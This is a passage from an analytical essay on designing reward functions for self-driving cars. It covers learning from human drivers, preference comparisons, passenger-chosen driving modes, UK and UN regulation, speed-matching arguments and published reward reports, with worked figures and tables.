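A more basic problem is that the method treats what people do as evidence of what is good. British roadside counts regularly find more than 40% of cars above the limit on free-flowing 30 mph roads. A reward function fitted to that driving would give speeding little or no penalty. The drivers may be in a hurry or may not have looked at the speedometer, and it is often impossible to tell which from the recordings. The driver who rushes the turn is also risking a pedestrian's safety to save himself time, so his behaviour isn't evidence of what the pedestrian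 would accept.

Himmelreich cites studies showing that drivers' willingness to give way varies with the pedestrian's age and race. A car that copied these drivers could learn the same discrimination. He adds that pedestrians may behave differently around automated cars, for instance by stepping out because they expect the car to stop, so even perfect imitation of human drivers might not suit the cars.

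Recorded traffic also mixes aggressive and considerate drivers, and a single reward function fitted to all of them can end up as an arbitrary average or favour one style. Koev's remedy is to learn driving skill from the whole mixture but have the designer set how much the car should care about its effect on other vehicles. He trained policies on recordings of simulated drivers and tested them at a simulated junction:

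| Setting | Reached the goal | Collided | Collisions per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 55% | 29% | 0.53 |
| Prosocial | 46% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Altruistic | 1% | 11% | 11 |

Koev describes the prosocial setting as giving up nine percentage points of arrivals for a six-point fall in collisions. The last column, calculated from his figures, makes that trade-off look worse, because the prosocial car had almost as many collisions per completed trip. The altruistic car hardly ever arrived and still crashed on one attempt in nine. The setting clearly changes behaviour, but these agents drive too badly to show what it would do in a competent car. Koev acknowledges that it also leaves out pedestrians and cyclists.

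Another way to learn a reward function is to show people two trips and ask which is better. The usual model gives the probability that they prefer trip A to trip B as

$$\frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward function until the probabilities it predicts match the answers people give when comparing driving videos. Unlike driving data, these comparisons can include the views of pedestrians and residents. But a video of a harmless fast turn looks the same whether the risk of a crash was one in a billion or one in a million. People can therefore judge comfort and courtesy from videos much better than the risk of rare crashes.

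Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to confirm a learned reward function is right without already knowing the right one. Most of their checks still apply. For example, a developer can calculate the learned function's indifference point and reject the function if the accepted crash rate is absurd.

### Letting the passenger choose

Passengers know better than a designer whether they are late or feeling sick, which is one reason to let them choose the driving style. Tesla's supervised driving software offers speed profiles named Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. In the faster profiles, the car also changes lanes more often. The US regulator NHTSA said in October 2025 that it was in contact with Tesla about Mad Max, and stressed that the human driver remained responsible. That month it also opened a wider investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas, after reports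 that cars using the software had run red lights and entered lanes in the wrong direction.

A driverless taxi has no human driver to hold responsible. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The review covers about 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not decided whether to grant the petition, and nothing in the file links the alleged speeding to a passenger's choice of profile.

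Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, tested a more restricted choice. Their simulated taxi interprets spoken requests as "fast", "comfort" or "stop". In both driving modes, the reward function deducts 10 points for each one-second step above the speed limit and 50 for a collision. Fast mode doubles the rewards for speed and for keeping a typical human following gap, while comfort mode penalises jerk.

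| Mode | Average speed | Average time gap to the car ahead | Collisions in 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4.51 m/s | 3.0 s | 0 |
| Comfort | 4.40 m/s | 6.4 s | 0 |

At these speeds, fast mode would save about a minute on a 10 km trip of about 37 minutes, but it would halve the gap to the car in front to three seconds. That is still a generous gap, so the loss of safety may be small. But 25 runs without a collision are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, crashes in as many as 11% of runs.

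The same collision penalty carries less relative weight in fast mode than in comfort mode. With an ideal speed and following gap, the car earns about 5 points a second in fast mode and 2.5 in comfort mode, so a collision cancels about ten seconds of ideal driving in fast mode and twenty in comfort mode. To keep the accepted risk the same in both modes, the designer would have to double the penalty in fast mode or limit risk separately.

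Passengers should be free to choose a smoother ride or pay for a quicker route, but they have much less authority over choices that put other people at risk. Himmelreich asks how far people should be allowed to pay their way through traffic or override safety features when they are late. A reasonable rule would allow only driving styles that keep the risk to people outside the car under the same limit. The developer would have to test how the car actually drives in each style, since equal penalties in the reward function don't guarantee equal risk.

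### What the law requires

Elected governments have a better claim than a passenger or a company to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence on them in 2025 and planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

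United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways, and also uses a competent and careful human driver as a reference. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is about 1.2 seconds. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026.

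The British Act and Regulation 157 are mainly about safety and obeying traffic rules. Traffic flow matters indirectly, since British prosecutors treat unnecessarily slow driving as an example of inconsiderate driving. Regulation 157 normally limits braking to 4 m/s² when the car stops itself because the driver has not responded, which incidentally makes the stop more comfortable. Neither sets a value for a minute or a kilowatt-hour. Both versions of the turn at the crossing could be legal, so the designer would still have to choose between them.

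Turning the law into a reward term is hard. Knox and colleagues note that penalties include fines, lost time and imprisonment, with no obvious way to convert between them, and that the rules differ by region. Using the fine as the price of an offence also gives bad results. If speeding brings a $200 fine and the police catch one offence in a thousand, the expected cost is 20 cents, so the car will speed to save a minute if saving a minute is worth 33 cents.

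Even that fine requires someone to charge. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

Liability law creates a different distortion. Himmelreich explains that American damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants lost. If a death costs a company $6 million in a rich district and $2 million in a poor one, a car that minimises expected payouts accepts three times as much risk in the poor district. The single national value of life discussed earlier would keep this bias out of the reward function, but the company's financial incentive would remain.

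### Speed limits when traffic is faster

Some developers have argued that strictly obeying traffic rules can be dangerous. In 2014 the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when the surrounding traffic did, because driving more slowly than everyone else could create a danger.

Suppose the limit is 100 km/h and traffic is moving at 115 km/h. If the next lane has ten cars per kilometre, 150 cars an hour will overtake an autonomous car that keeps to the limit. Matching the traffic's speed avoids this, but gives the car 32% more kinetic energy in a crash. It also saves nearly four minutes over 50 km, so a company has a commercial reason to accept the argument that matching traffic is safer.

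The evidence for that argument is mixed. David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways found higher crash rates among cars travelling well below or well above the average speed, but some of the slow cars were probably slowing to turn. The Adelaide study described earlier found no significant increase in risk for slower cars. Keeping to the limit in the slow lane therefore seems a sensible default, with exceptions for brief manoeuvres that avoid a specific danger.

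The case for matching the speed of traffic also weakens as fleets grow. Other drivers have to overtake a single robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit, but if a third of the cars kept to the limit, they would slow many of the others down. A large operator therefore partly determines the traffic speed its cars would be matching.

Assertive driving can be legal. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars had become bolder in San Francisco traffic. Waymo described its aim as "confidently assertive" driving and argued that overly passive cars disrupted other road users. That is a good reason to take a legal gap at a junction without waiting for a perfect one, but a poor reason to turn faster past a parked van, which may hide the people at risk.

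### Publishing the reward and its reasons

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes that organisations publish a report on what a system optimises, why they chose that objective and whom the system affects. The report would also list measures to monitor that are not part of the reward, and log every change. Organisations would keep updating it after the system went into use, rather than treat it as a one-off safety report.

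Their traffic example is an invented deployment near Oakland, California, based on research with the Flow simulator. A central controller advises automated cars near a motorway exit how to drive so that stop-and-go waves die out. Its reward is

$$r = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v| - 0.1\sum_i \max(1 - h_i,\, 0)$$

where v is the average speed of traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 m/s and $h_i$ is the time gap in seconds between automated car i and the vehicle ahead.

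Publishing the formula lets outsiders test it. If ten automated cars each followed half a second behind the vehicle in front, the total deduction would be only 0.5 points, which a 1.8 km/h increase in average speed would offset. The formula therefore barely discourages tailgating. It also rewards average speed, and in the merging experiment that kind of reward led agents to hold cars on a slip road. The example's list of extra measures includes the longest time any vehicle spends in the area, which would reveal a stranded car.

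The invented log shows how a problem might develop:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The system goes into use, with a review by the state and two cities every six weeks |
| February | Results fall short of the simulation, so the team lengthens the simulated road from 500 m to 800 m |
| April | Officials find that the system slows diesel vehicles, and start measuring this without changing the reward |
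| May | Far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit |
| June | Residents complain about diesel traffic and noise on their streets, and officials set up a task force |

The residents' complaint can be traced to the controller from the record. But more than ten weeks passed between the first warning and the emergency meeting in June, and the reward was still unchanged at the end. Officials had a measurement but no threshold that required them to act on it. The fall in diesel congestion at the exit may have looked like a success, because nobody was measuring the side streets. Only the two city departments had a formal right to contest the system's performance, and the affected residents lived in a third city.

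A robotaxi company could publish a similar document for the turn at the crossing, stating the value it places on a second of a passenger's time, its limit on pedestrian risk and the crash rate that would force a change. It could publish these figures without revealing the rest of its reward function, which companies may worry competitors would copy. Regulators would also need the power to demand changes, and pedestrians and residents would need a way to challenge the figures before someone is hurt.
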